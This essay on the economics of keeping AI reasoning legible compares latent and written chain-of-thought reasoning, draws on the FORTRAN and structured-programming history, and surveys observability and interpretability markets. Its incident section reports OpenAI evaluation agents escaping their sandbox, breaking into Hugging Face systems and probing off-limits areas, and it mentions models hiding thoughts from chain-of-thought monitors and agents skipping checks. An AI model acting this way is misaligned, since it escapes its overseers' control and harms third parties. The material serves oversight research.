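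*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) develops a version of the measure to support a proposal that AI companies disclose how much latent reasoning their designs allow. Unusual designs can still be largely transparent. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) examined a model that refines a draft over several passes and concluded that it kept most of the transparency benefits of ordinary written reasoning, though future latent models might not.

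### What latent reasoning saves

Shen and colleagues (2025) reported that CODI, a method for replacing written reasoning steps with unwritten ones, matched written reasoning on school mathematics with a reasoning chain 3.1 times shorter. The result came from a model the size of GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards. In OpenAI's sample response, 1,024 of the 1,186 billed tokens are reasoning. The same compression would cut the total to about 490, a noticeable saving for a firm that serves millions of such requests.

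The saving has come with a loss of accuracy in somewhat larger models. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, the August 2026 comparison of written with latent reasoning, used a model with 1 billion weights and two latent methods:

| How the model reasons | School mathematics, % correct | Common-sense questions, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning before the answer | 25.5 | 68.3 |
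| Written | 61.9 | 62.9 |
| Latent (CODI) | 55.5 | 66.4 |
| Latent (SIM-CoT) | 56.1 | 64.4 |

On mathematics, latent reasoning recovers most of the benefit of written reasoning but scores about 6 points lower. On common-sense questions, the model did best with no reasoning, so requiring legible reasoning would sacrifice little performance there. In these experiments, written reasoning is slower than latent reasoning but more accurate on tasks where reasoning matters. That accuracy advantage would disappear if latent methods caught up, and small published models are weak evidence of what a leading laboratory could do with far more computing.

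### The monitorability tax

Keeping a model legible can also mean giving up some performance even when the architecture stays the same. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI called this a "monitorability tax" in March 2025. They found that a model penalized in training for bad thoughts in its chain of thought may learn to hide them, so a developer might have to forgo the gains from training on that text to keep it legible.

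OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) applied the term "tax" to something easier to measure. The researchers trained models whose initial training compute varied by a factor of about 100, then let each one think for different lengths of time. A small model that thought for longer could match a large model that thought briefly, and it was easier to monitor. This fits the narrow-channel account, in which a larger model does more work per token and so needs to write less down. The tax is the extra computing needed to run the small model for longer, or a slight loss of ability if the computing budget stays the same.

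Unlike a sparse network, this option is available to any developer today. But OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one did not fit the trend well. The ability tests covered mathematics, science and coding, and the comparison did not include how long customers would have to wait.

OpenAI also found that monitoring was more effective when the developer asked the model a follow-up question after it answered, such as whether it had used a hint, and read the new chain of thought. This helped especially when the model had thought only briefly the first time. A firm could limit the extra computing by asking follow-up questions only in suspicious cases.

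### Evidence that the cost may be small

Some training makes a model's reasoning easier to monitor even without rewarding clear reasoning. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) trained two small models with rewards only for correct answers and proper formatting. They scored monitorability by multiplying the share of cases a monitor correctly flags by the share it correctly clears. A monitor that gets 80% right on each kind of case scores 0.64.

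In the first 300 training steps, the monitorability score rose by as much as 0.11 with mathematics data and 0.17 with exercises in following detailed instructions. After that, the mathematics runs fell 0.04 from their peak, while runs on a mixture of all the data types gained another 0.09. Adding a final stage of instruction exercises raised one model's score from 0.542 to 0.639. A developer may therefore be able to improve monitorability somewhat by choosing better training data, which costs much less than developing a new architecture.

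Monitorability did not reliably rise with the models' ability, and letting them write at greater length could hold it back even as their results improved. Xiong and colleagues attribute the gains in monitorability mainly to more predictable answers and closer attention to the prompt. They did not find that the models had come to depend more on their written reasoning, which would make that reasoning legible by design.

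The August 2026 study offers a different reason to think legibility requires little loss of performance or extra computing. Researchers gave models a hint containing the correct answer, then tested whether a monitor could tell when the hint had changed the response. In mathematics, written reasoning often revealed the hint's influence, because the last calculation contradicted the answer in 79% of cases where the model relied on the hint and in 4% of the others. On common-sense questions, the models wrote plausible support for whatever they answered, so the text helped much less. The most consistent monitor was a probe, a small program trained to read the model's internal numbers, which worked for both written and latent reasoning. The task and the monitor's access to the internals affected detection more than whether the model wrote its reasoning down.

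That result weakens the case for giving up much performance or computing to keep reasoning in text, but the evidence is limited because the researchers had trained the models to rely on hints and tested only one base model. The probes also lost more accuracy in latent models when tested on a new set of everyday questions. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the probe's score fell 0.05, to 0.76, with written reasoning. It fell 0.17, to 0.74, with one latent method and 0.25, to 0.53, with the other. A probe also needs access to the model's internals, which customers of a closed model don't have. Replacing text with probes might let the developer keep monitoring the model but leave customers and the public with no way to follow its reasoning.

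### Whether cheaper computing removes the cost

Falling computing prices largely offset the cost of legibility for tasks where better performance eventually stops being useful. Once a legible model reads scans as well as a hospital needs, its tenfold computing penalty matters less each time computing gets cheaper, and a rival gains little by spending more. Programmers made a similar bet when they accepted slower programs from early compilers.

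Developers of general models have no such ceiling, because a rival can spend its savings on a better model. Madsen and colleagues found that the prediction error of their ordinary models was roughly proportional to computing raised to the power of −0.06. On that curve, a design that needs ten times the computing to reach the same error has an error about 15% higher at any given computing budget. Cheaper chips improve both designs but don't change this ratio.

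If the price of computing halved every year, a tenfold penalty would put a legible model a little over three years behind an opaque one. A thousandfold penalty would put it ten years behind, and a 15% penalty about ten weeks. Many customers already use open-weight models that are about six months behind the frontier, so it seems legible models could survive a delay of weeks without a mandate, though probably not one of three years, except among buyers who cannot use an opaque model at all.

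A small model that thinks for longer also keeps its user waiting, because it writes each token only after the one before it. Buying more chips does little to speed up a single chain of reasoning. A bank reviewing loans overnight could accept the delay more easily than a programmer watching the screen.

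## Why high-level languages and structured programming won without being required

Programmers in the 1950s also had to choose between programs that people could read and programs that ran faster, and no law required either. In April 1957, IBM released Fortran, a good tool for writing readable programs, for its 704 computer. By the autumn of 1958, Fortran was producing more than half the instructions for the 704.

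### From machine code to FORTRAN

A processor can carry out only simple instructions written as numbers, such as adding the number stored at one address to a running total. The first programmers wrote these numbers themselves. BCS, the British professional body for computing, explains that assembly code replaced the numbers with short names, which a program called an assembler converted back. But each line still stood for roughly one instruction, so a reader had to work out the formula from hundreds of small steps. Backus (1976), in *Programming in America*, describes programmers using every trick they could think of to make a program fast enough to justify the cost of running it.

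A compiler lets people write the formula instead. Backus led the IBM team that built the compiler for FORTRAN, a language close to ordinary algebra. Backus, Beeber and colleagues (1957), in *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System*, solve a quadratic equation in one line:

`ROOT = (-(B/2.0) + SQRTF((B/2.0)**2 - A*C))/A`

The compiler turns this line into machine instructions, and it calculates B/2 only once even though the formula uses it twice.

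The argument for building FORTRAN was mostly about money. Backus (1981), in *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III*, recalls that computer centres in 1954 usually spent at least as much on programmers as on the computer, and that debugging took between a quarter and a half of the computer's time. If a centre spent the same amount on each and debugging took half the machine time, programming and debugging made up three-quarters of the total cost. That share would grow as computers got cheaper.

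Few people believed a compiler could produce fast programs. Earlier tools had slowed computers down by a factor of five or ten. Programs then spent most of their time in routines for floating-point arithmetic, which hid a lot of waste elsewhere. The 704 did this arithmetic in hardware, about ten times faster, so the waste would now be noticeable. Backus thought customers might reject FORTRAN if its programs ran only half as fast as hand-written ones. Most of the future 704 owners who heard the team's plans were sceptical.

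So the team put most of its effort into making the compiled programs fast. A program working through a table of numbers could calculate each entry's address from its row and column, which takes a multiplication. A good programmer would notice that the entries were evenly spaced and just add a constant to the previous address. The compiler analysed the program's loops to find where it could do the same. It also simulated the program to estimate which parts would run most often, and used this to allocate the 704's three index registers, which held numbers for adjusting addresses. The whole system took 18 person-years. According to Backus, no other compiler handled loops as well until the mid-1960s.

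Compiling FORTRAN programs was slow. *FORTRAN* (Backus and Heising, 1964) mentions a program that took 20 minutes to compile, 10 of them on a step that left it unchanged. But FORTRAN saved programmers much more time than that. In one early case, a programmer who had taken a one-day course wrote a job in four hours, using 47 statements, which the compiler turned into about 1,000 instructions. The first results were wrong, but the programmer traced the error to a single statement, rewrote it and got the right answer. Writing the same job by hand might have taken three days, plus debugging.

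That example came from FORTRAN's own makers, but a customer reported similar savings. Ryckman, in *Transcript of Discussant's Remarks*, recalls that FORTRAN cut programming effort at General Motors' research laboratories by a factor of five to ten. The total cost of a typical job, including computer time, fell by a factor of 2.5. Engineers could also write their own programs instead of waiting for one of the 15 to 20 full-time programmers. Within eight months, FORTRAN accounted for 40% of the work on the laboratories' 704. In April 1958, more than half of 26 surveyed sites used it for most of their problems.

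### The break-even point

A simple calculation shows why the speed of the compiled program mattered so much. Suppose a program costs $1,000 in labour to write in assembly code and $200 in FORTRAN, which is the cautious end of General Motors' range. FORTRAN saves $800 in labour. Let M be the cost of all the computer time the assembly version will ever use, and let s be the extra running time of the FORTRAN version as a fraction. FORTRAN is cheaper overall if

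s × M < $800

| Running time of the FORTRAN version | FORTRAN is cheaper if M is below |
|---|---|
| 25% longer | $3,200 |
| Twice as long | $800 |
| Five times as long | $200 |
| Ten times as long | about $89 |

When readable code took five or ten times as long to run, it saved money only for programs that ran very little, but there was still a market for it. Before FORTRAN, IBM offered a slow system called Speedcode. *Anecdotal Fortran* quotes a passage in which Backus defends it as often the cheaper way to solve a problem, because it saved so much coding and testing.

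As computing gets cheaper, FORTRAN becomes the cheaper choice for more programs. A program with M = $1,600 that runs twice as long in FORTRAN costs $2,600 in total if coded by hand and $3,400 in FORTRAN. If computing becomes four times cheaper, the totals fall to $1,400 by hand and $1,000 in FORTRAN.

People used some of the savings to write larger programs, as Ryckman notes, so computing bills did not simply shrink. But FORTRAN II, released in 1958, let programmers combine FORTRAN with assembly code, so they could hand-write just the part that used the most time. The computer scientist Donald Knuth later advised ignoring small gains in efficiency about 97% of the time, in a passage that Skarupke (2025) quotes in *Revisiting Knuth’s “Premature Optimization” Paper*.

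In the earlier model's terms, the $800 is b, the firm's own benefit, and s × M is c. Once b exceeded c, FORTRAN could spread even if no one considered its benefits to outsiders.

### Programs without jumps

FORTRAN made formulas readable, but a long program could still be hard to follow, mainly because of the "go to" statement, which makes the computer jump to any labelled line. Someone reading a labelled line can't tell how the computer got there, or what it has already done to the data, without searching the rest of the program for jumps to that label.

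IBM's *Spacelab Software Development and Integration Concepts Study Report* (1973), written for NASA, shows the same logic with and without jumps. In the version with jumps, five jumps lead to the final step, and the computer can also reach it from the line above. In the version without them, the final step comes after all the branches have closed, so a reader can see immediately that every route ends there.

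In his 1968 letter *Go To Statement Considered Harmful*, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra argued against jumps in programs. He argued that people are good at understanding fixed relations but much worse at picturing processes that unfold over time, so programmers should make the order of the text match the order of events as closely as they can.

In 1966, Corrado Böhm and Giuseppe Jacopini proved that any program that fits on a flowchart can be written without jumps, using only three forms of control: sequence, choice between alternatives, and repetition while a condition holds. Many programmers still thought complicated problems required jumps. One way to remove them is to number the boxes of the flowchart, store the number of the next box in a variable, and have a single loop run whichever box the variable indicates. The converted program is no easier to read than the original, so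 programmers who avoid jumps still have to do the work of making the program clear.

Managers found the theorem useful anyway. Mills (1986) explains in *Structured Programming* that programmers could no longer claim a problem was too hard for the method. If they said a structured program would be too slow, they had to write one to prove it, and by then they usually understood the problem well enough to find a good solution. A company imposed this rule on its own staff because it expected to save money.

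The best-known success was an online archive system of about 85,000 lines of code that IBM delivered to the *New York Times* in 1971. Similar systems crashed several times a day, but this one crashed once in its first year. It needed 25 changes that year, about a third of which corrected definite errors. F. Terry Baker, who reported on the project in 1972, thought such teams could probably double normal productivity, while Mills cites an internal IBM study that put the project at five times the norm. Baker described the team as relatively experienced and above average, and it was also trying several other new methods.

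IBM's work for NASA offers a better comparison. Apollo and later Skylab each needed one system to simulate flights and another to control them. On Apollo, both teams used the older methods and were about equally productive. On Skylab, the control team kept those methods and its productivity hardly changed, while the simulation team switched to structured programming and became three times as productive. However, IBM had an interest in the result, and Mills, who reported it, was a leading advocate of structured programming.

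A complete ban on jumps proved too strict. Knuth argued in 1974 that some jumps make a program better. *Code Read 5* (2007), a reader's summary of that paper, notes that newer statements, such as one for leaving a loop early, could replace almost all of them. Roberts, in *Loop Exits and Structured Programming*, found that students who couldn't leave a loop from the middle often failed to solve simple problems. Readable control also didn't always make programs slower. *Programming without goto* reports that removing jumps from the Bliss language avoided some work while programs ran and gave the compiler clearer information for optimising them.

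Controlled experiments contributed surprisingly little to the adoption of structured programming. Sime, Green and Guest found that people who had never programmed made fewer mistakes with structured choices than with jumps, but the sample was small and the setting artificial. In *Conditional program statements and their comprehensibility to professional programmers*, Green compared jumps with two structured notations. Programmers had to follow a program forwards in one experiment and work out what conditions would lead it to a given point in the other, which is closer to what an engineer does when looking for a fault. Love measured understanding by how many lines people could recall in order, and tested too few people to settle much. Vessey and Weber reviewed the formal studies in *Research on Structured Programming* and found relatively few, with generally weak evidence in favour. The industry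 seems to have adopted structured programming because of projects like IBM's, well before anyone had shown experimentally how much it helped.

### How far the precedent carries over to AI

Readable code won partly because the people who paid for it also read it. General Motors' programmers wrote, debugged and changed FORTRAN code. An AI developer's engineers are in a similar position when they read a model's chain of thought, so the precedent gives some reason to expect legibility to developers. It gives much less reason to expect the other kinds, since software companies could write readable source code and withhold it from customers. Governments later required a readable language, Ada, for some software, but FORTRAN had succeeded long before.

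The saving also came quickly. The programmer with the 47 statements found the faulty one by studying the output, and fixed it without looking at any machine code. Finding a fault in a neural network's weights takes much longer, even in OpenAI's sparse models. It is often faster for developers to change the training data and try again without finding out what went wrong inside the model. A chain of thought is closer to FORTRAN because an engineer can read it in minutes, but reading it is only useful if the text reflects how the model reached its answer.

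A bigger difference is that programmers edited the readable text itself. When they corrected a FORTRAN statement and compiled the program again, they fixed the fault in every later run. Correcting a model's chain of thought may fix one answer, but it leaves the model unchanged. Mills describes some programmers who wrote structured code that a tool translated into ordinary FORTRAN. When they were in a hurry, they were tempted to patch the translation directly. After such a patch, the structured code no longer described the program they were running.

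Compiled code has stayed unreadable for decades without much harm, but a network's weights lack the readable source that specifies what compiled code does. The instructions that the FORTRAN compiler produced often astonished the team that built it. But apart from compiler bugs, those instructions computed what the FORTRAN text specified, and whoever had written the relevant part of the compiler could explain the changes. A network's training code and data are readable too, but nobody can work out from them what the network will do with a new input.

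FORTRAN also needed a compiler that made readable programs run nearly as fast as hand-written low-level code. AI has no equivalent for fully readable networks, since sparse models still need far too much computing and Steerling-8B is only partly readable. The AI problem is also harder in one respect, because a readable network may give worse answers, which customers can't fix by waiting, while a compiled program gave the same answers as a hand-written one, only a little later.

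### Whether code written by AI stays readable

Cheaper computers favoured readable code as long as programmers stayed expensive. Coding agents, AI systems that write and change software with little supervision, are now making programming labour cheap too. Suppose an agent could write the assembly version of the earlier program for $10 and the readable version for $2. The readable version would save only $8 in writing costs, so if it took twice as long to run, it would be cheaper overall only if M were below $8. Readable code therefore needs some other advantage to survive.

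On GitHub, the site where many programmers store and share code, AI agents drafted more than 40% of the changes proposed in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). 24/7 Wall St. (2026) quotes Elon Musk's forecast that AI would write finished machine code directly instead of using programming languages, probably by the end of 2026.

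The evidence so far suggests that the industry is not abandoning readable languages. Nearly 80% of new projects on GitHub in 2025 used one of six ordinary languages, according to It's FOSS's *GitHub’s 2025 Report Reveals Some Surprising Developer Trends*. In August 2026, AI News (2026) reported that the choice of languages was narrowing as agents spread. Slashdot's *Will AI Force Source Code to Evolve* mentions attempts at languages designed for AI, none of which had attracted meaningful use. GitHub's figures aren't conclusive, because they would miss software built without source code. But if the industry were abandoning readable languages, it would probably show more interest in the replacements.

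Agents have their own reasons to use readable languages. Ronacher (2026) points out in *A Language For Agents* that they do much better in a language they saw in training, though Ronacher also expects new languages designed for them. An agent that wrote machine code directly would have to do the compiler's job. Existing compilers already do that job predictably and in milliseconds, as *Why “Skip the Code, Ship the Binary” Is a Category Error* notes. *Back to the Future* (2026) argues that readable code helps agents navigate a large program without filling their context window, the limited amount of text they can take in at once.

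The same paper gives a reason unrelated to the market: laws and regulations require people to audit some software. As with lenders' scorecards, these requirements make it hard to tell how much readability would survive without them.

Code can be written in a readable language without anyone understanding it. *Fast and Hard Code* describes people releasing agent-written programs in languages they don't know. *When AI Stops Writing Code for Humans* discusses "write-only code", which agents produce and people never review. In an experiment with a small game, *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) found that coding agents made people more productive but reduced their understanding of the program. Among people who used an agent, those who ended up with shorter code and fewer comments understood it better. This is only a correlation, but developers could easily test whether concise code improves understanding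 by having agents write more concisely.

Agents currently seldom make readability a goal. *Do AI Agents Really Improve Code Readability?* (2026) searched the descriptions that agents attached to their changes and found that only 0.3% mentioned readability or something similar. This search probably missed changes that made code clearer but whose descriptions didn't mention it. Neglect can still become expensive for the firm itself. *Does code quality still matter?* (2026) warns that companies which let people change code carelessly eventually can't adapt it fast enough to meet business needs.

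That cost gives firms a reason to keep their code maintainable, but other agents could increasingly do the maintenance. If agents come to work equally well with code that people find baffling, firms will have a much weaker commercial reason to keep code human-readable than they had in 1957, when a person had to find the faulty statement.

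## What AI developers pay for to see inside their own systems

FORTRAN paid for itself partly because programmers could find their mistakes faster. AI developers need to find mistakes too, and what they buy is good evidence of the kind of visibility they value. Many buy observability tools, which record a running system's inputs, steps, tool calls and costs so that engineers can trace a fault. Far fewer buy tools for examining the computations inside the network.

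### One failed run

The company Port of Context built a sales and marketing agent that kept failing partway through its task. From outside, the problem looked like an unreliable tool or inconsistent model performance. AAIF's *Agent observability*, a guide from an industry foundation for agent software, explains that the team found the cause only when someone counted tokens.

An observability tool stores each run as a trace, a tree with the whole run at the top and an entry below it, called a span, for every model call and tool call. AAIF's sample span records an agent's search of a list of software issues, which took 1.2 seconds, used 500 tokens and cost about a fifth of a cent.

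The numbers in the trace below are invented, but the run fails in the same way as Port of Context's agent. The model costs $3 per million input tokens, and its provider refuses any call that would take the customer above 300,000 tokens in a minute. The whole run takes less than a minute.

| Span | Tokens | Cost | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model call 1 | 20,000 read | $0.06 | OK |
| Tool: search customer records | 30,000 returned | – | OK |
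| Model call 2 | 50,000 read | $0.15 | OK |
| Tool: fetch web pages | 60,000 returned | – | OK |
| Model call 3 | 110,000 read | $0.33 | OK |
| Tool: fetch old messages | 50,000 returned | – | OK |
| Model call 4 | 160,000 read | – | Refused: rate limit |

The error appears on the last line of the trace, but its cause is in the earlier lines. Each call includes everything so far, so every long tool result makes all the later calls bigger. The first three calls use 180,000 tokens, and the fourth would bring the total to 340,000. An engineer who saw only the error message might ask the provider for a higher limit, but the trace shows that the tools are returning whole documents.

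Port of Context's solution was to have the agent look up only the tool descriptions it needed and run several tool calls from a short script that filtered the results. If this cut the first call to 4,000 tokens and each tool result to 1,000, the four calls would use 22,000 tokens and cost about 7 cents.

The engineer can make this diagnosis without knowing how the model works internally, and can diagnose many other faults on AAIF's list the same way, such as an agent that works from an outdated document or repeats the same action in a loop. These faults often trigger no error message, but they are visible in the sequence of steps. AAIF advises teams to write their run summaries from the trace rather than from the agent's own account of what it did.

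Developers with full access to a model also work this way. Aktagon's *How We Built Our Multi-Agent Research System* (2026) summarises how Anthropic's engineers added tracing to find out why their research agents failed. The engineers monitored the agents' decision patterns without reading the conversations.

### What the shared format records

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for the records that software produces as it runs. Its conventions for generative AI standardize the names used in these records, so a firm can change observability suppliers without rewriting its software. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* lists three popular coding agents that can already export data through the standard: VS Code Copilot, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code.

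By default, a trace in this format includes the model's name, the number of tokens in and out, how long each step took and why the model stopped writing. It leaves out prompts, answers and the details of tool calls because these may contain private data, but developers can choose to include them. The standard is unfinished. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved these conventions to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release from it by 21 August.

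Even with every tracing option turned on, a trace can't show why the model chose one tool over another unless the provider lets the customer see the model's reasoning. A recent version of the conventions added a count of reasoning tokens (Greptime, 2026), so an OpenAI customer could log how much reasoning a model did, but not the reasoning itself.

A trace also doesn't show whether the answer was right. Teams need separate tests for that, called evaluations, but a test of the final result can miss mistakes along the way that a trace can show. AAIF cites AgentLens, a 2026 study of coding agents that classed 10.7% of successful runs as lucky passes because the agents had retried blindly, broken things that worked or skipped checks.

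### How many firms use these tools

The highest adoption figures come from LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering*, a survey of 1,340 people in late 2025. It found that 89% of organisations had some observability for their agents and 62% could inspect individual steps and tool calls, but only 52% ran evaluations on test sets. These figures probably overstate adoption elsewhere, because LangChain sells an observability product, LangSmith, and 63% of respondents worked in technology. In the survey, 57% said they had agents in production. Claw Times reports that the monitoring company Datadog, using records from over a thousand customers, found only 18% of organisations using agent frameworks at the start of 2026, up from 9% a year earlier. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because firms can build agents without a framework, but the gap is a reason to treat the survey's figures with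 caution.

Langfuse, which makes an open-source observability platform, offers evidence from actual sales. The database company ClickHouse bought it in January 2026. Orrick, which was Langfuse's law firm, reports in *Open-source LLM Observability* (2026) that Langfuse had more than 2,000 paying customers less than three years after its founding in 2023, over 26 million software installs a month, and 63 of the 500 largest American companies among its users. The customer count is more informative than the installs because automated systems often reinstall the same software many times a day.

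On the same day, ClickHouse announced that it had raised $400 million at a $15 billion valuation, according to SiliconANGLE's *Database maker ClickHouse raises $400M, acquires AI observability startup Langfuse* (2026). Most of that value belongs to its database business, but the purchase of Langfuse shows that an established infrastructure company expected AI records to be worth owning.

These tools appeal partly because they help control spending, which makes them easy for a manager to justify. *You can't debug what you can't see* (2026), a guide from the cloud software foundation CNCF, recommends watching for sessions that cost more than average and for identical tool calls in a row, which can reveal a loop before it becomes expensive.

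### Tools that read the network

The numbers inside a language model are hard to interpret because each one contributes to many unrelated ideas. A sparse autoencoder is a second network meant to separate those ideas. Engineers train it to convert a list of, say, 4,096 internal numbers into a much larger set of features, and then to rebuild the original list from those features. The training penalises it for using many features at once, so each list activates only a few. People then read the passages that activate a feature most strongly and label it, for example, as "email addresses".

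A probe is simpler and detects a single property. Engineers collect examples with and without that property, then find weights that separate the two groups. Suppose the model's internal numbers are 2, −1 and 0.5, and the weights are 1.5, 0 and −2. The weighted sum is 2, which a standard formula converts to an 88% probability that the property is present. A real probe might use thousands of numbers, but it still takes very little computing. On the podcast Latent Space, staff from the start-up Goodfire discussed probes that add almost no delay.

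Anthropic published another method, the J-lens, in July 2026. It calculates how small changes in a model's internal numbers would affect the chance of each possible word, which shows which words the model is close to producing at that point. Bergmann (2026) explains in *What Anthropic’s J-space research means for the future of AI* that the method can detect concepts missing from the written chain of thought. All three methods are applied after the fact.

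Goodfire is the clearest test of whether such tools sell. It raised $50 million in 2025 from investors including Anthropic, and $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Its first product, Ember, let developers adjust a model's features directly. Its current one, Silico, is for companies that train or fine-tune their own models. Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software* advertises health checks on a model's internals and help diagnosing failures, and offers access on request. In its funding announcement, *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, the company was still looking for "a few select design partners" for custom models.

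In one documented use, the Japanese company Rakuten applied Goodfire's methods to detect personal data in several languages. AI Engineer's *AI interpretability and model research tools* describes a talk that contrasted this approach with the costly practice of having a second language model check the text. Rakuten would benefit from cheaper monitoring, which doesn't require anyone to understand the whole model.

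Goodfire also examined a biological model built by the company Prima Mente and found a new class of biomarkers for detecting Alzheimer's disease. This result is more impressive because the model had learned something scientists did not know, and people could extract it only by looking inside the model. Goodfire also reports halving the rate at which a language model made things up, but in its own experiment, not a customer's. All of these accounts come from Goodfire or its staff, and none is an independent measurement of what a customer earned or saved.

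In an April 2025 essay, Amodei predicted a bigger commercial role for this research. He wrote that Anthropic would try to turn interpretability into a unique commercial advantage, especially in industries that highly value explanations of decisions, and he urged competitors to invest in it too. The evidence since then supports only part of this prediction. Investors agree that interpretability could be valuable, and the Prima Mente result suggests that it can produce something worth paying for. But neither that result nor Rakuten's monitoring involves a bank or hospital choosing a model because it could explain a decision. Anthropic also published the J-lens, which works on other companies' models, so the method alone gives Anthropic little lasting advantage.

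### How OpenAI used readable reasoning after an incident

Developers also see inside their systems by reading the chain of thought. Hashim notes that OpenAI had caught misbehaviour this way while training a model. The method's biggest test so far came later, in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their isolated environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

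Hugging Face hadn't built the agents and didn't have their reasoning, so it had to work from what they did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company used AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions and reconstruct the attack, which is a good result for a log.

OpenAI could also investigate why the agents had behaved that way. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its staff reviewed chains of thought, actions and final outputs from both the test and earlier training. They found that agents had increasingly probed off-limits parts of their environment during one training run, that training then reinforced this behaviour, and that the agents rarely gave up on tasks that seemed impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one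 another during the incident.

In response to these findings, OpenAI is now training its models to stop safely or ask for help when a task is broken. Its explanation is still partly a hypothesis, since it says only that the reinforced behaviour may have contributed to the incident. But no one could have traced the incident to a particular training run from a list of 17,000 actions at Hugging Face.

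The reasoning would have been more useful earlier. OpenAI had readable chains of thought, monitors that could check them and a strong private interest in doing so, but it was not running the monitors on these tests. It estimates that its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI had improved the monitors with hindsight from the investigation. It now requires this monitoring for all training and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools.

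Reading the reasoning was also expensive. OpenAI invited three outside researchers to investigate. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that they spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and used roughly $400,000 of computing credits from OpenAI. That is about $300 per transcript, although some of the credits went on analysing the agents' messages to one another.

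There was too much text for anyone to read in six days, so AI agents did most of the reading and produced over a thousand pages of analysis. The agents made mistakes that the researchers sometimes took a while to notice, and short extracts were hard to interpret without a lot of surrounding context. So even when every step is in words, people may have to rely on another opaque system to follow the steps.

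### Why records sell better than understanding

Langfuse alone has more than 2,000 paying customers, while Goodfire works with a small number of partners. Investors value Goodfire more for what they hope it will sell later than for what customers buy now. This comparison leaves out the largest developers' in-house spending, such as Anthropic's on the J-lens or OpenAI's on computing for chain-of-thought monitoring. That spending could be far more than Langfuse or Goodfire earns.

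The difference makes sense given what most customers can change. In LangChain's survey, 57% of organisations did no fine-tuning. A firm that rents a closed model couldn't repair the model's internals even if it could see them. But the firm can rewrite a prompt, remove a tool or filter a result, and a trace helps with all of these. Understanding the network is mainly useful to the far smaller number of firms that train models.

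A log can replace some of the benefits of legible design. Firm B in the earlier example gained 110 from legibility and would have stayed legible at a cost of 100. Suppose a cheap log would let B find faults worth 30 of that 110. Legibility would then add only 80, so B would switch to the opaque design even if no rival had done so first. Better observability tools could therefore weaken the case for legibility while making each firm's own systems easier to run.

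OpenAI's investigation suggests that logs are a weaker substitute for readable reasoning when the fault comes from training. Developers of large models therefore have a private incentive to keep reasoning readable, at least to themselves. Their customers have less reason to insist on it. If a supplier switched to a model that used latent reasoning, the customer's traces would still record tool calls, delays and costs, and an engineer could still find the tool that returned 60,000 tokens.

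## Whether buyers can tell a legible system from one that only appears legible

Some customers will want more than a log of tool calls. A bank that has to defend its decisions may be willing to pay for a model whose reasoning it can follow. But it has to choose among suppliers whose models all write fluent reasons, and perhaps only some of those models used the reasons they give.

### Qualities that buyers can't check

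Economists classify the qualities of a product by when a buyer can check them. In 1970, Phillip Nelson separated search qualities, which buyers can inspect before they pay, from experience qualities, which they discover through use. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter) gives clothes as an example of the first and wine of the second. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence qualities, which buyers can't judge even after use. Their typical example was repair work, according to *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006). A driver whose car runs again still doesn't know whether the mechanic needed to replace the part.

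An AI product has search, experience and credence qualities. A customer can look up the price of a coding model before buying it, and finds out whether its code works by using it. Legibility is a search quality in a points table, because the buyer can read the whole table before buying. In a language model it is mostly a credence quality, because the buyer can see that the chain of thought is clear and the answer is right, but cannot tell from either whether the model needed the text to reach the answer.

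Competition doesn't necessarily keep sellers honest about qualities that buyers can't check. *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* (Chiu and Karni, 2020) models a competitive market in which customers can't assess the service they need before or after buying it, and finds that no equilibrium is free of fraud.

### How imitations drive out the real thing

Even without outright fraud, legible products can disappear. In 1970, the economist George Akerlof explained why with used cars, some of which are "lemons" with hidden faults. The same argument works for AI, here with invented numbers for a hospital buying a model:

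| | Legible model | Imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Worth to the hospital | $120 | $80 |
| Cost to supply | $105 | $70 |

If half the models on sale are legible and the hospital can't tell which, it will pay at most their average value, $100. A supplier of legible models would lose $5 on each sale at that price, so it leaves the market. Hospitals eventually realise that only imitations remain, and the price falls to $80. Each sale then creates $10 of value, instead of the $15 that the sale of a legible model would have created.

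Legible suppliers can cover their costs only if they make up at least 62.5% of the market. Even then, they would make more by selling imitations. If 75% of models were legible, the price would be $110, and a supplier would make $5 on a legible model but $40 on an imitation.

Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, tested how buyers behave when some AI systems are lemons, or low-quality systems. Their 330 participants judged loan applications, hotel reviews and possible skin cancers, and could either decide themselves or delegate to one of ten AI systems. Participants with no information about the systems used AI too little when lemons were rare and too much when lemons were common, and they learned little over 30 rounds. Showing participants each system's accuracy, but not the quality of its data, helped them avoid lemons, though less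 so when lemons were common. Participants who saw both accuracy and data quality could pick a system that was right 90% of the time, yet they delegated only 58% of their decisions.

The experimenters fixed the mix of systems, so the study can't show whether good suppliers would leave. But participants kept using AI when most of the systems were bad, which suggests that suppliers of systems that only appear legible might not lose many customers. Legibility should be harder to judge than the accuracy and data quality in this experiment, because users can often spot a bad answer but not a false reason for a good one.

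### Reasoning that omits the reason

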